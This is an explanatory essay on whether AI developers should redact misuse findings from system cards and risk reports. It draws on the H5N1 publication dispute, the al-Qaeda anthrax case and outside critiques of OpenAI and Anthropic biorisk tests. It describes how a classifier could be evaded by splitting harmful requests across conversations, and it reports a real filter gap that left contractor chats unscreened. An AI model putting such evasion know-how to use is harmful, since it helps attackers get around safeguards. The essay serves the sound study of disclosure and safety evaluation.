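# Leaving deliberate misuse out of public risk assessments of AI releases

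## What a public risk assessment says about misuse, and the ways to leave it out

Companies that build large AI models publish documents about how dangerous those models are. These documents usually cover misuse, which is harm that someone deliberately causes with a model's help, such as by having it explain how to make a biological weapon or break into someone else's computers. Governments, scientists and the public read the documents to judge whether a release is safe. People who want to cause harm can read them too, so developers sometimes shorten the part on misuse, black out passages in it or leave it out.

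### System cards and risk reports

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model release to describe the model's tests, capabilities and safeguards. Some companies call it a model card or a safety card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological danger, uses "model report" for all of them. These reports often look like scientific papers, but in-house teams and outside evaluators produce the tests behind them under heavy time pressure, and McCaslin and colleagues complain that the reports frequently lack basic details of method.

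A risk report periodically assesses the risk from all of a developer's models and safeguards together. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commits to one every three to six months in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks. Company specialists draft the report, and colleagues and usually outside experts comment on it. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy then approve it and pass it to the board. At least 200 employees receive the full text, while the public receives a version that may be redacted. The August 2026 report ran to 186 pages, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong.

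System cards and risk reports overlap a good deal. A system card concentrates on what one model can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first the company issued under its present policy, also describes how well the safeguards work and gives a judgement of the overall risk. Here, "public risk assessment" means any document in which a developer tells the public how dangerous a model is, including both of these kinds.

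Readers of public risk assessments include users, policymakers, investors and insurers, all of whom *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists among those who need to verify that promised safeguards exist. California's Senate Bill 53, as the law firm ZwillGen summarises it, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and a system card can fulfil that duty.

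### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Misuse requires a person who intends the harm, whereas nobody intends an accident, such as a model giving a patient false medical information or writing faulty code that brings down a payment system. A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend, so the harm starts with the model's own behaviour. Anthropic's February report covers this kind of harm under the heading of sabotage and describes it as "AI autonomously causing harm". In its chapters on weapons, the harm starts with people, such as individuals or small groups with limited resources who use a model to obtain a chemical or biological weapon.

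Most actual cases of misuse are less dramatic than that. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people tried to use Claude for cyber operations, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons development and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Risk assessments concentrate on the severe end of this range. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The paper defines the first two by the malicious actors a model would enable, so they are misuse in the sense used here.

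Automated research fits poorly into the division between misuse and accidents. In Anthropic's account, very fast research under human control could upset the balance of power between nations, and the same research done by models with dangerous goals could end in harm that no person chose. The division still matters for publication, because a description of how to misuse a model may help someone do it, while a description of how an accident might happen gives little help to anyone, since nobody sets out to cause one.

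### What a misuse analysis contains

The misuse analysis is the part of a risk assessment that covers who might misuse the model, how much it would help them and how well the safeguards would stop them. It usually begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, how, and with what resources. The choice of actor affects the rest of the analysis, because a model that repeats textbook chemistry may help a beginner a great deal and a professional chemist hardly at all. Anthropic therefore writes separate threat models for small groups seeking known weapons and for better-resourced teams seeking new ones.

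Capability tests come next. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. In red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report, among many other things, how many questions a benchmark contains, what a sample question looks like, how people scored on it and which safeguards were active during the test. The safeguards matter because a developer that tests a model only with its refusals in place will record low scores, and those scores stop being informative once someone finds a jailbreak, a technique for getting past the refusals.

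The most important result is uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it. In the simplest case, it is the success rate of people with the model minus the success rate of people without it. The size of the uplift depends on what other tools people have when they don't have the model. OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk, which METR quotes, measures help to novices relative to the tools available in 2021. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The 2023 baseline already includes some help from AI, so the same model can show less uplift against it.

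Safeguards are measures that make misuse harder. Anthropic's February report lists classifiers that check conversations and block dangerous ones, vetting of users exempted from those classifiers, and controls against theft of the model. An honest analysis also covers known weaknesses, where the safeguards fail or have failed. Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed that, for eleven months, blocking classifiers against biological weapons had not run on chats with the company's contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes this gap as more serious than the findings that most of the press had led with.

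The last part of an assessment is an overall rating. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new ones as low with substantial uncertainty. Such a rating is only a few words long, so readers need the earlier parts of the assessment to judge whether to believe it.

### The degrees of withholding

A developer that has reached a finding about misuse can publish it in full or hold it back to different degrees. The finding below is invented, as are all its numbers. In full publication it would read:

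> We recruited 60 adults who could write simple programs and had no training in computer security. Each had two days to break into a copy of a hospital's network. Of the 30 who could use the model with its safeguards switched off, 12 got in, compared with 3 of the 30 who had only a search engine. In a separate test, our blocking classifier stopped 96 of 100 harmful requests when testers put each request into one conversation, but only 35 of 100 when they spread each one over several. We rate the risk as moderate.

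From this a reader can work out that the model raised the success rate from 10% to 40%, an uplift of 30 percentage points, and that the groups were small enough to leave a rough 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 51 points. Given the figure of 35, a critic also has good grounds to argue that "moderate" is too lenient. An attacker learns to spread requests over several conversations.

A summary keeps the conclusion and loses the resolution:

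> In a controlled trial, novices with the model broke into a test network more often than novices with a search engine. Our classifier blocks most harmful requests, though it is less reliable against some methods. We rate the risk as moderate.

This wording withholds the method from attackers, but it also withholds the trial size, effect size and failure rate from critics. "More often" would be equally true of 4 successes against 3.

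In a marked redaction the developer removes text and puts a notice in its place. The first four sentences, about the hospital trial, stay as they were, and the rest becomes:

> We then tested our blocking classifier. It stopped 96 of 100 harmful requests when testers put the whole request into one conversation. [We removed this passage because it describes a weakness that an attacker could exploit.] We rate the risk as moderate.

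This tells the reader more than the summary did, because it keeps the uplift figures. The reader also knows that a weakness exists and can ask whether the company has fixed it and who else has seen the passage. But the reader cannot tell whether the classifier stops 35 requests in the harder test or 90. Anthropic calls a report "significantly redacted" when someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. Removing this one sentence would probably meet that definition, because the rating depends on that sentence.

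Silent omission uses the same text without the notice:

> We then tested our blocking classifier. It stopped 96 of 100 harmful requests when testers put the whole request into one conversation. We rate the risk as moderate.

Every sentence is still true, but nearly every reader will believe that the classifier stops 96% of attacks. A summary that leaves out the clause about "some methods" can mislead in the same way. The developer could also delete the finding entirely, and then readers would never learn that the trial took place.

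The last possibility is exclusion from analysis, a decision not to assess the hazard at all, in public or in private. The developer recruits no volunteers and tests no classifier. A frank public version would be one line long:

> We did not assess whether this model helps people to break into computer networks.

A less frank one would have nothing on the subject. Either way nobody has the finding, including the developer.

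| Degree | Did the developer make the analysis? | Can a reader tell that something is missing? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full publication | Yes | Nothing is missing |
| Summary | Yes | Detail, yes; a dropped point, no |
| Marked redaction | Yes | Yes |
| Silent omission | Yes | No |
| Exclusion from analysis | No | Only if the developer states the exclusion |

### Not publishing an analysis and not making one

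Readers of a system card with no passage on computer networks can't tell whether the developer silently omitted the whole finding or excluded the subject from its assessment without saying so. A developer that ran the trial and kept quiet still knows that its classifier fails against divided requests, so it can repair the classifier, delay the release, or warn a government. Without the trial, it would not know that any of these steps was needed.

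Selected outsiders, such as an evaluator, an auditor or a government body, can examine the unredacted assessment in a confidential review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), for instance, drew on a version of Anthropic's February report with five passages that the public version lacks. European rules treat doing the analysis as a duty in itself. Developers that sign the code of practice for the most advanced models, set out in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, agree to complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover what they send to the EU's AI Office.

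A developer may also leave a hazard out of one document because another document covers it. The thresholds in Anthropic's scaling policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, a separate compliance framework deals with cyber risk. When a document omits a hazard, the developer may never have analysed it, may have kept its analysis private, or may discuss it elsewhere.

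A proposal to "leave misuse out" could mean any of these, so anyone discussing misuse and publication needs to distinguish them. The usual security argument, that a published analysis might help an attacker, applies only to publishing. One could extend it to doing the analysis at all, because a document that doesn't exist cannot leak, but the developer would then design its safeguards without knowing what they have to stop.

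### Security and the other reasons for leaving things out

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes the security problem as a trade-off in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The Forum says that more detail about a test lets other researchers repeat it and gives the public better grounds to trust the result. The same detail can create an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. It can also create an attention hazard, where the report teaches no technique but alerts someone to a possibility they had not considered.

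The trade-off gets harder as the results get worse. A developer whose tests show that a model cannot help with a weapon has little to withhold, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that some experts want more openness about such claims. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little beyond the level of risk. If this practice were followed consistently, the public would get the least evidence about the most dangerous models.

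Developers also withhold information for reasons unrelated to attackers. Anthropic lists legal duties, intellectual property and personal privacy alongside public safety, among other reasons. The California law permits redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). A topic can also be missing without any redaction because it is out of scope. If a company decides that a document will cover only certain catastrophic risks, the document will not include ordinary fraud.

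These reasons often occur together. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers keep certain training data private and cites misuse, proprietary concerns and attention hazards in the same sentence. If the notice in the invented example had read only "passage removed: sensitive", a reader could not have known whether the missing text would help an attacker, show a competitor how the classifier works, or merely embarrass the company. A security reason weakens once engineers have fixed the flaw, and the Forum suggests that developers could share the details more widely then, or after a set time such as twelve months. A trade secret may keep its value for much longer, and protecting it does nothing for public safety. Embarrassment doesn't justify leaving anything out, though it has been a powerful motive elsewhere. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated its emissions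 tests and that the drug company Merck obscured troubling data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction in its risk reports and to aim for a brief justification, but warns that in many cases this will be "very high-level". Such a justification may not let a reader tell which motive led to the redaction.

The question is when, if ever, a developer should leave some or all of its misuse analysis out of a public risk assessment for security reasons. If it should, the remaining questions are how much it is justified in withholding and who outside the company should see the withheld material.

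## How publishing a misuse analysis could help an attacker

Security is a reason to withhold part of a risk assessment only if that part would teach an attacker something useful. An attacker gains almost nothing from reading that a company has a blocking classifier, but may gain a lot from one sentence about how to get past it.

### Kinds of information hazard

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom catalogued the ways true information can lead to harm. He did not try to estimate how common or serious each one is, so his categories can be used to describe the danger in a passage but not to show that the danger is large.

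A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint of a bomb. In a misuse analysis, the details might be the exact wording of a request that got past a classifier, or the model's full answer to a question about a weapon. An editor can usually find and cut such passages without losing the surrounding argument.

An idea can be hazardous even without details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs. Proof that something can be done also helps attackers, because they then know that their effort need not be wasted. The invented hospital trial would be such a proof, and a short summary would convey the point about as well as the full account.

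An attention hazard can come from facts that are already public. An attacker has many possible methods and must find one that will work for him. Suppose there are 20 methods, only one is within his reach, and he needs two months to try each. If he tries them in random order, he will need 10.5 attempts on average, or 21 months. If a published threat model narrows the list to four and the right one is among them, the average falls to 2.5 attempts, or five months, although he has learned no technique. Bostrom adds that the better defenders are at identifying their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

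A signalling hazard arises when someone's words or actions reveal something about them. Bostrom gives the example of able researchers, who may avoid a topic that attracts cranks because working on it would make them look unserious. A risk assessment can similarly reveal facts about a developer. If a company describes months of testing on biology but only an afternoon on computer networks, an attacker can guess where its defences are weak.

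Withholding an analysis can also reveal information, because, as Bostrom warns, an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. He mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Attackers who read a redaction notice that mentions a weakness, like the one in the invented example, learn that there is something to look for. A vaguer notice would give less information to attackers and honest readers alike.

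### What each part of the analysis gives away

An attacker can learn from the threat model that a route exists and that specialists take it seriously. How much this matters depends on the attacker. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), Lewis, Millett and colleagues argue that defenders lose little by sharing easily discovered facts if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, since such attackers probably know them already. But publishing even an easy fact can be risky if the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, because many of them would never have found it on their own. So when a misuse analysis is about novices, the fact that any expert already knows the information is a weak defence of publishing it.

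Capability tests can show which step of a harmful project is hardest and where the model helps most. Lewis and colleagues compare such a project to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous, and any one piece is less hazardous while many others are still unknown. For example, if a project has five steps, and an attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of four and a 5% chance of completing the other, his chance of completing all five is about 3%. Help that makes one of the easy steps certain raises this to less than 4%, whereas help that raises the hard step to 50% raises it to about 33%. If two of the five steps had a 5% chance, the same help with one of them would only raise his overall chance from about 0.2% to 2%.

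An attacker can learn from a test report where to get help, even though the report does not supply the help itself. If a company publishes its results step by step, he can see which steps he could leave to the model and which still require a trained specialist. Lewis and colleagues note that information is especially hazardous when it can substitute for a resource that the attacker lacks. A single average score over all the steps would hide the differences between them from him, but it would also prevent a critic from seeing whether the model had removed the main obstacle or only made the easy parts quicker.

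An attacker can use the uplift figure to judge whether the model is worth the effort. With figures from several companies, they could also choose the most helpful model.

The description of the safeguards is the part of a misuse analysis that comes closest to instructions. Bostrom calls this kind of danger an enemy hazard and gives the example of a burglar who knows where the householders keep their money and when they will be home. Details of a known gap in a classifier, or of the rules by which a company exempts some users from its classifiers, would help an attacker in the same way. For example, if the company publishes what evidence it accepts from a biology laboratory, an impostor knows which documents to prepare. The overall risk rating reveals the least, since a rating of "moderate" includes no method or target, although a high rating may attract people who want to misuse the model.

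### What an attacker could learn by asking the model

Reports about AI models probably don't help attackers much, because attackers can use the models themselves. Writing about biological research, Lewis and colleagues say that information poses a high risk only if it gives a significant capacity for harm beyond what is already widely available. Their test also applies to reports about AI models. Once a company has released a model, any information users can readily get from it is widely available.

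Publishing a model's capability scores gives an attacker little help. Reporting that a model answered 70% of the questions in a virology benchmark doesn't reveal any of the virology needed to answer them. An attacker can also ask the model his own questions, and he learns more about his project from the answers than from an average score.

An attacker can learn some extra information even from a score. A novice can't easily tell whether a model's confident answer is correct, but a developer can pay specialists to check. If the developer then reports that the model's advice on a particular step is reliable, a novice no longer has to guess. Developers also test models with the safeguards switched off, so some of their scores measure abilities that ordinary users can't access without a jailbreak.

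The argument is much less convincing for weaknesses that nobody has repaired. The classifier in the invented example let through 4% of harmful requests made in one conversation and 65% of those spread over several. If each attempt has an independent chance of success, an attacker who doesn't know about the weakness needs 25 attempts on average to get one request through, while one who does needs between one and two. Each blocked attempt also gives the company a chance to notice him and close his account. He might discover the method by experiment, or someone else might publish it first, but the report would save him time and reduce his risk of being noticed.

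Fixing the classifier would end this advantage, but some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. They can't fix the copies people already have, so a weakness in such a model may stay useful to attackers for as long as people run it.

An attacker is also unlikely to learn from the model how the company's staff vet laboratories for exemptions or protect the weights against theft, because a model does not normally have that information. He would have to test those arrangements by applying under a false name or attempting a break-in, and both are riskier than reading a document.

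### Al-Qaeda and the warnings about biological weapons

A well-known piece of evidence for the attention hazard is a message from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. Zawahiri wrote it on 15 April 1999, about a book he had been reading on biological weapons. According to the excerpt in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, he said that al-Qaeda had noticed such weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them", through repeated warnings about how simply people could make them from materials that were easy to get. Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, quoted the message in the *Atlantic* in 2004, after buying two computers in Kabul that the seller said had come from Atef's office.

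He may have been thinking of William Cohen, the American defence secretary, who in November 1997 held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. Milton Leitenberg, who has written several studies of biological weapons, argued in the Los Angeles Times (2006) that persistent hype was "almost certainly the single major factor" in making terrorists interested in such weapons.

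One message is weak evidence for so strong a claim. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, the command structure that al-Qaeda formalised in the early 1990s already included a committee on weapons of mass destruction. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traced the group's interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Still, Zawahiri was describing his own side's thinking in a private message, and he had no obvious reason to credit his enemies falsely. Lewis and colleagues also say that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda's programme. They cite the earlier case of Japan, which took the Geneva protocols' public repudiation of biological weapons as a sign that Western powers thought the weapons useful, and went on to develop and use them.

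Al-Qaeda's interest did not lead to a weapon. The programme began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. A Pakistani microbiologist who worked for it could not obtain a strain of anthrax that causes disease, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had to abandon a laboratory in Kandahar after the American-led invasion of October 2001.

Cohen and other officials had said that these weapons were easy to make, and that point stayed with Zawahiri. Anyone can say that without revealing a method. A developer makes a similar claim when it publishes a summary saying that a model gives beginners substantial help with a weapon, and redacting technical details doesn't remove that claim. But how much new attention a document can attract also depends on what people have already heard. Leading AI companies have for some time named biological weapons among their main concerns, so one more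 system card that names them adds little. A report that singled out a less familiar route could add more.

### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

Details about methods should be easier to withhold than a general warning. In 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel that advises the US government, tried to keep such details out of two papers on influenza.

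H5N1 is a bird flu virus that is often fatal in people but does not spread reliably between them. Lewis and colleagues cite World Health Organization figures of 454 deaths among 860 confirmed human cases since 2003. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the virus contagious in a mammal. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had reached the same general conclusion through a different experiment. Both teams used ferrets, a common model for how influenza spreads in people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

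The board reviewed both papers that autumn and unanimously recommended that the journals publish them without certain details. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board's members thought the main result was important because until then nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. They also thought the full papers would let others make a strain that spread through the air. They hoped redaction would allow the journals to warn the world without revealing the method. Selected scientists would receive the full information, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*.

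No workable system existed for giving the data only to qualified researchers and health officials. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified in many countries, send them the data securely, and keep it from spreading further. The following March, NSABB was still calling for a "feasible, secure mechanism" to do this, and it described many of the unanswered questions as legal ones.

At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, participants discussed unpublished data and the authors clarified their findings. The authors then revised both papers. The board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March to read the new versions and question the authors. Its agenda also included a classified security briefing. This time it voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific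 clarifications. On 20 April the National Institutes of Health said the health secretary agreed, in a statement listed on NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* page.

The majority concluded that the revised papers would not let anyone misuse the research in the near future, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New evidence also persuaded them that knowledge of the mutations could help health officials monitor wild strains and prepare vaccines. They also worried that other countries would think the United States was withholding useful health information, which could damage cooperation against pandemics. The minority thought that Fouchier's viruses did spread between ferrets and seemed as dangerous as the original strain. They doubted that existing surveillance programs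 could make much use of knowledge of the mutations soon.

The first recommendation may still have been right, because both the papers and the evidence changed before the reversal. Even in March, the board said that Fouchier should not add anything that would enable someone to build a virus both lethal and transmissible. But its members split two to one on whether the text was dangerous, although they had read the same paper and heard the same experts. Staff who redact a misuse analysis have to make the same kind of judgement.

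Lewis and colleagues think that late attempts at secrecy can make matters worse, because a public quarrel over whether to release a finding draws attention to it, shows attackers which methods experts fear most and rewards people who want notoriety. They and NSABB want researchers to consider the problem before the work begins. An AI developer could likewise decide before a test which results to publish and who will see the rest.

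Secrecy can also hide mistakes. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, with the journal's agreement, because no treatment existed. Lewis and colleagues point out that this left fewer groups able to work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original claims about the sequence and the antitoxins. An AI company could similarly overestimate a danger, and its redactions would make the error harder for outsiders to find.

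A warning may also keep other people from repeating a dangerous experiment. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, and critics feared that someone might alter smallpox in the same way. The Australian government thought publication safer, largely because another team might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without seeing the danger. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs. Lewis and colleagues still think disclosure needed a stronger justification than in the botulinum case, because vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation. By the same reasoning, a developer that finds a flaw in its classifier may have good reason to warn rivals whose classifiers share it, and could do so privately.

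### Legal limits on publication

A government can sometimes prevent publication whatever the researchers decide, although the usual presumption is that research should be open. Lewis and colleagues cite a 1985 American policy that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and a clause in Germany's constitution that protects freedom of research. Governments make exceptions mainly through security classification, which limits who may see information, and export control, which limits what people may send abroad. The Dutch government tried to use export control on the H5N1 work. Critics have called both methods inappropriate for biology.

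Classification and export laws could both affect what an AI developer says about weapons tests. If a government laboratory supplies classified questions, the developer can't publish them and may not be free to publish the model's answers. Export rules could cover a detailed technical answer about a controlled pathogen, since anything on a public website is available in every country. These laws would probably give a developer much less reason to withhold a benchmark score or an overall risk rating, because neither contains such technical knowledge.

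The same rules can hinder private sharing. A reviewer without a security clearance can't read a classified passage, and sending controlled technical data to an evaluator in another country may require a licence.

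## What outside readers can check when the analysis is published

When a company publishes its misuse analysis, outsiders can look for mistakes in it. A reader can take a claim, such as "this model cannot help a novice make a weapon", find the test the company offers as evidence, and ask whether the result would have been different if the claim were false. The answer often depends on a number the company left out, such as how well human experts do on the same questions, or on a danger threshold that nobody has explained. Once a critic points this out in public, the company can supply the number, change the claim or defend it, and other readers will notice if it doesn't respond.

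### OpenAI's tests of o1-preview

Luca Righetti, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this kind of check in November 2024. In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity, he went through the system card for o1-preview, a model OpenAI had released that September. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

OpenAI had rated the risk from its previous model, GPT-4o, as "low". It rated o1-preview "medium" because the new model was significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning an attack. A "high" rating would have meant the model could help someone with only basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a weapon. OpenAI's voluntary policy would then have required it to add safeguards before release. It decided against "high", reasoning that making such a weapon takes hands-on laboratory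 skills that the models cannot replace.

OpenAI was still developing a test in a real laboratory, so it relied on three multiple-choice tests. Righetti argued that a substitute test can rule out a danger only if it is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it. A model that can't find the mistake in a written protocol probably can't coach a beginner through a real experiment. If the model does find the mistake, the test doesn't show whether it can coach a beginner, because coaching may still be too hard for it.

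The first test, ProtocolQA, measures whether a model can find the errors in basic laboratory instructions. OpenAI reported a score of 81% for the final model but gave no human score. Righetti found in the benchmark's original paper that experts using Google had scored about 79%. So the model did about as well as experts on a test that OpenAI cited as evidence of the model's limits.

Righetti could conclude less from the second test, which covered tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that published papers tend to leave out. A near-final version of o1-preview scored 69.1%, against 66.7% for GPT-4o. OpenAI published no example questions, no expert score and no score for the final model, so he couldn't tell whether 69% was a failure. Even an expert may not score near 100% if some of the questions are faulty, and Righetti noted that only 43% of the virology questions in one popular benchmark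 were free of errors. The model might also have scored 90% on one pathogen and 40% on another, which would make it much more dangerous for the first. Publishing example questions might have helped an attacker, but it is hard to see how publishing the experts' average score could.

The model clearly trailed experts only on the third test, which covered planning how to copy and combine pieces of DNA. It scored 39.4%, compared with about 60% for experts using specialist software and 20% for guessing. Righetti suggested that a model with the same software might catch up. But he also reported that the US AI Safety Institute had given o1-preview such tools and found no clear effect on this test, which counts against his suggestion.

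He also noticed that four of the five results OpenAI reported for this test were exactly 39.4%, although the benchmark has only 41 questions. A single run over the whole set can't produce that score, because 16 correct answers would give 39.0% and 17 would give 41.5%. Thirteen correct answers out of 33 would give 39.4%. OpenAI may have used part of the set or averaged several runs, and neither would be improper, but outside readers can question such details only if the company publishes the score.

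Righetti concluded that he couldn't tell whether the model met OpenAI's definition of "high", so he did not show that "medium" was wrong. He doubted whether OpenAI could tell either. He said he could do the analysis only because OpenAI had published so much, and that other companies published much less.

The discussion under the essay contains no answer from OpenAI, but the creator of BioLP-bench, another test of laboratory troubleshooting, commented there. Righetti had cited that test as further evidence because o1-preview scored 36% on it and experts an estimated 38%. Its creator cautioned that his experts were graduate students, whereas the ProtocolQA team had used scientists with PhDs, so the two expert scores Righetti had used to criticise OpenAI might not be comparable.

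### Epoch AI's comparison of eight developers

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) looked at eight developers. They found no published results of biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Anthropic had reported ten such tests for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI four for o3 and o4-mini. By then OpenAI was using an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, in which a model can't choose its answer from a list. This change fits Righetti's complaint about multiple-choice questions, though OpenAI may have made it for other reasons.

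Ho and Berg could clearly interpret only the results of public benchmarks, because anyone can look at sample questions. This helped them catch a probable mistake. Anthropic had described the Virology Capabilities Test as saturated, meaning too easy to measure further progress, because models had outscored experts. But expert virologists average only 22.1% on it, and the best model at the time scored 43.8%, so the test could still measure much more progress.

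The private tests were harder to judge. In one trial, Anthropic had people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, some with Claude's help and others with only the internet. The internet-only group scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at a fivefold improvement, which would be 125%. If the maximum score is 100%, no model could cross that threshold, and if the maximum is higher, readers need to know what it is. Anthropic had published neither the range of scores nor the marking scheme.

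Anthropic also gave a threshold of 0.8 for "raw uplift", without a formula. Ho and Berg guessed that it meant the score with the model minus the score without it, divided by the score with the model. That formula gives 0.8 for a fivefold improvement, since (125 − 25) / 125 = 0.8. But they thought plain subtraction was the more natural definition, and it would give 100 percentage points. Readers using different definitions could therefore disagree about how close the model came to the threshold in the same trial.

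Ho and Berg accepted that Anthropic may have had a good security reason to keep the marking scheme private. But developers often also left out the range of possible scores, the red-teamers' qualifications, and how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance. The same security reason doesn't clearly apply to these details, so Ho and Berg doubted that avoiding information hazards was the full explanation. They concluded that outsiders could do little more than trust the companies' claims, even for the companies that had shared the most.

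Anthropic attracted this criticism partly because it had published a threshold. Ho and Berg found no clear thresholds for individual tests from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, so readers had none to criticise. This may lead a company that cares about its reputation to publish less, unless readers criticise a missing threshold as readily as a bad one.

Despite their objections, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Their reasoning is compatible with Righetti's. OpenAI needed its tests to show that a danger was absent, whereas Anthropic had said only that it could no longer rule the danger out, and ambiguous tests are enough to support that claim.

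### Checks on Anthropic's documents in 2026

Critics were still raising some of the same problems in 2026. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), a LessWrong essay, examines Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need for a new chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers thought the public evidence supported that conclusion, so publication let outsiders confirm a company's judgement as well as dispute it.

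The reviewers were less happy with how Anthropic reached its conclusion. Much of the evidence came from the opinions of human experts, possibly fewer than ten in all and only three for chemical weapons. In an automated test on designing RNA sequences, people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and the researchers' time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the people received two to ten times the resources. Those prices alone give a ratio of 6 to 15, so the reviewers' estimate also needs explanation.

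The complaint holds whatever the exact ratio is, because a model may score badly when it runs out of budget, and a low score is reassuring only if the model lacks the ability. The reviewers asked Anthropic to show how the score changes as the budget grows, or to justify the budget it chose. They also noticed that outside bodies had examined a near-final version of the model for the risks of its acting on its own, but that Anthropic mentioned no such examination for chemical and biological weapons.

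Readers can also check the arithmetic of a threat model. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, including its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from a new biological weapon. By his account, Anthropic put the chance that a given group attempts such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon or accidentally releases it at 5% to 20% per decade.

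Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 200,000, and the high ones 1 in 500. The overall estimates he quotes run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Each is exactly ten times the corresponding product, which suggests that the calculation assumes about ten such groups. Mowshowitz asks how many groups there are, and thinks the 5% to 20% chance of use is far too low. Readers who agree with him can substitute another number. Doubling the upper figure to 40%, for example, raises the top estimate to 1 in 25. An attacker could do the same calculation, but would learn nothing from it about how to make a weapon or which safeguards are weak.

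### The gap in Anthropic's classifiers

Outsiders can examine only what a company has thought to analyse. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons affected the human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. It lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with the classifiers, until April 2026. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had access in that time and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with a model rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

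Outside vendors had vetted these people. Anthropic admitted in its August report that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about, those seeking known weapons. It added in a footnote that such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026.

The cause was a software flag meant for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so when a classifier would have raised an alarm, the system neither stopped the conversation nor passed it to a reviewer. Anthropic could only find out what people had asked by going back to the raw transcripts.

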